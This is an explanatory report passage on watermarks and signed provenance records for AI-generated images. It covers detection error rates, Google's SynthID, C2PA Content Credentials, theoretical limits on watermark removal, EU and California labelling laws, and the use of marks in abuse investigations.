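If a detector requires at least 40 of a watermark's 48 bits to agree, about one unmarked image in 605,000 would match by chance. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images would therefore get about 1,650 false matches. Raising the threshold to 44 bits would reduce the expected number to less than one, but the detector would miss more edited images that carry the watermark.

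At a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99 per cent of unaltered generated images. They detected 84 per cent after cropping away nine-tenths of each picture, and 65 per cent after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression together.

### False matches in practice

The calculation assumes that the reader extracts random, independent bits from unmarked images. Fernandez and colleagues found that their reader did not do this at first, and corrected its output. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the formula also averages the false-match rate over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for many images. If nine keys in ten never produced a false match and the tenth matched 10 per cent of unmarked images, the average would be only 1 per cent.

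Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys for each of three image watermarks, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They called a key bad if its rate exceeded 1.5 per cent. They also tried calibration, setting each key's threshold by testing the key on a sample of unwatermarked photographs. Each figure below is the worst result across their image collections.

| Method | Average false positive rate | Bad keys | Bad keys after calibration |
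|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.70% | 11.9% | 26.4% |
| Tree-Ring | 0.48% | 4.8% | 40.1% |
| VideoSeal | 0.73% | 4.3% | 11.7% |

Calibration worked well on similar photographs but could worsen results on different material, such as chest X-rays. This is a concern for abuse images, which developers cannot lawfully collect for calibration.

A stricter threshold helps because a low average limits how many keys can be bad:

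share of keys with a false positive rate above r ≤ average rate / r

For a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, Dao and colleagues recommend a threshold at which the average rate across keys is 0.0025 per cent. With a 48-bit mark, this requires 39 matching bits instead of 33. At the stricter threshold, none of the keys they tested was bad, and all three methods still detected at least 99.9 per cent of marked images. For a threshold of 40, the formula guarantees that at most about 0.13 per cent of keys have a false positive rate above 0.13 per cent. Most keys may do far better, but the guarantee for any one key is much weaker than the average rate of one in 605,000.

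### Google's SynthID

SynthID, Google's watermark, is the most widely used system with published test results. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain that one network adds the mark to a finished picture and another detects it. Because the mark doesn't depend on how the picture was made, Google can use it with any generator. Training aims to:

minimise average detection errors on edited images, while keeping d(original, marked) ≤ ε

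Here d measures the visible difference between the two pictures, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A stronger mark would survive more editing but might become visible.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of ordinary edits, including cropping, rotation, compression and filters, and set the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent. Meta's WAM was the strongest competing watermark overall.

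| Edits | Marks detected, SynthID-O | Marks detected, WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are far better than those synthetic-image detectors usually achieve on altered images. But Google tested its own product, and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a million false matches in a billion unmarked images. Google also calibrates SynthID's threshold on sample images. Dao and colleagues criticise this approach, but they tested only the text version of SynthID, so their results don't show whether the image version has the same weakness.

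SynthID-O can also carry a 136-bit message, which could identify the generator or customer. Reading the whole message is harder than detecting the mark. After the most severe combinations of edits, 89 per cent of the bits were correct on average, leaving about 14 wrong. A practical system would therefore need to repeat information or add error correction.

More than 180 billion images and videos carried SynthID watermarks by October 2026, including some made with other companies' generators, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose watermarked images the detector can recognise, with Apple to follow soon.

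According to the SynthID detector's website, a negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the generator may not use SynthID or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that people make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products, but that the documents for the new site give no accuracy rates. The site also prohibits bulk checks by software, so it can't be used to screen a platform's uploads or the contents of a seized computer.

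### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance records, which companies often call Content Credentials. The generator calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture, puts it in a record with details such as the tool and the time of creation, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the hash still fits the picture. The check fails if somebody changes the picture, rewrites the record or attaches it to another picture.

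The signature on a provenance record reveals tampering but can't keep the record attached to the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that records can disappear during uploads and downloads, and that resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can also break them. A screenshot is a new file that contains the visible picture but not the record. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the pixels, though it usually provides less information.

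OpenAI began adding C2PA provenance records to its images in 2024 and SynthID watermarks in May 2026. An example in its developer documentation shows why two signals are useful. The check finds no SynthID watermark, but the C2PA record lists OpenAI as the issuer, the model used and the time of generation to the second.

Some cameras also sign provenance records. According to daily.dev, Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to do this natively, and Meta plans to label photographs that carry such records on Instagram. A valid camera record could help rebut a false claim that a photograph was AI-generated. However, people who photograph abuse have good reason to remove anything that might identify their device.

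### How many companies use marks

Among 50 widely used image generators, only 38 per cent had adequate watermarking and 8 per cent adequately labelled deepfakes, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). These figures give each system equal weight, so they don't show the share of images that carry a mark. A few very large services may produce most of the marked images.

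Adoption by platforms is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026. But an organisation can join without preserving records on upload or showing them to users, so membership is weak evidence of what happens to an image after someone shares it.

### The limits of strong watermarks

Determined users can remove or forge watermarks. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that removal can't be fully prevented. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as moderate cropping or compression.

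The proof shows that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and repeated changes of this kind can reach a broad range of other good outputs efficiently.

Under these conditions, an attacker who doesn't know the key can efficiently obtain an unmarked output of at least equal quality with high probability. This is possible because a watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of all good outputs. Otherwise, many images that were never watermarked would also count as marked.

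Both assumptions are plausible for image generators. Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and also removed watermarks from images in experiments. But the theorem only requires the attacker's final image to fit the request as well as the original did, not to show the same picture. Someone who needs to preserve a particular person's likeness and every detail of a scene may have a harder task. The result also doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which can still identify images from people who don't try to remove them. Gowal and colleagues likewise consider perfect security impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

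### Labelling laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Providers of generators already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Both dates have passed, but it is too early to tell how far the rules have raised the 38 per cent found in 2025.

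Ball objects that a provider can comply with the duty even though the person who receives an image learns nothing from the mark, because only a machine can read it. This is a fair criticism of the duty as consumer protection, but it matters less to police and platforms, provided they have access to the detectors.

Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but the law can't stop an offender who runs a model at home from removing the mark. A label also doesn't make an abusive image lawful. The EU's separate ban on systems that generate such images applies whether or not the systems mark their output.

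California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires providers to embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free detection tool. Providers must also let users add a visible label. A 2025 amendment delayed these requirements from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

The amendment also extends the law beyond developers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data found in a file and must not knowingly strip it. Sites that host generators must not knowingly offer any that lack the required disclosures, which could affect open-weight models. From 2028, camera makers must let users add provenance data to new photographs.

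### What marks can do in abuse cases

If an abuse image carries a readable mark, investigators can identify the service that made or edited it and ask the company for its records. Knowing when the image was generated could help the company find the request and the account. OpenAI's public checking tool does not identify the user, so police would still need the company's cooperation.

A provider could instead give each user a separate key. Fernandez and colleagues tested this idea with a separate copy of the model for each user. The program then compares an image with every key, which increases the chance of a false match. If p is the chance for one key and there are N users, the chance of at least one false match is:

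1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a threshold of 40 matching bits and 100,000 users, the chance of wrongly matching an image to a user is about 15 per cent, which is far too high for a criminal accusation. At a much stricter threshold, Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could identify the right user for 98 per cent of unaltered images, but only 40 per cent after several edits. User-specific keys would also make lawful images traceable to their makers, so providers would need strict rules on who may look up a user.

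Watermarks can also help investigators separate synthetic images from photographs of victims, but they aren't conclusive. SynthID marks images that AI has edited as well as those it has generated, so a marked picture may still show a real child. A forged watermark or a false match could be just as misleading. Gowal and colleagues suggest also comparing a marked image with fingerprints of images the service has generated, which would make forgery harder.

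A missing mark provides little evidence about whether an image is synthetic. Suppose police have 1,000 new images, half of them synthetic, and one in ten of the synthetic images has a readable mark. Police can identify 50 synthetic images by their marks. Of the remaining 950 images, 450 are synthetic, so the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is 47 per cent, down from 50 per cent before the check.

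The share of abuse images that carry a watermark could well be low, because people who use open-weight models can leave it out. The first Stable Diffusion release added its watermark in a separate step that users could easily disable. Building the watermark into the decoder makes it harder to disable, but people who control the model's weights can still change them.

Even an unremovable watermark would not prevent a generator from making an abusive image or undo the harm to the person it depicts.
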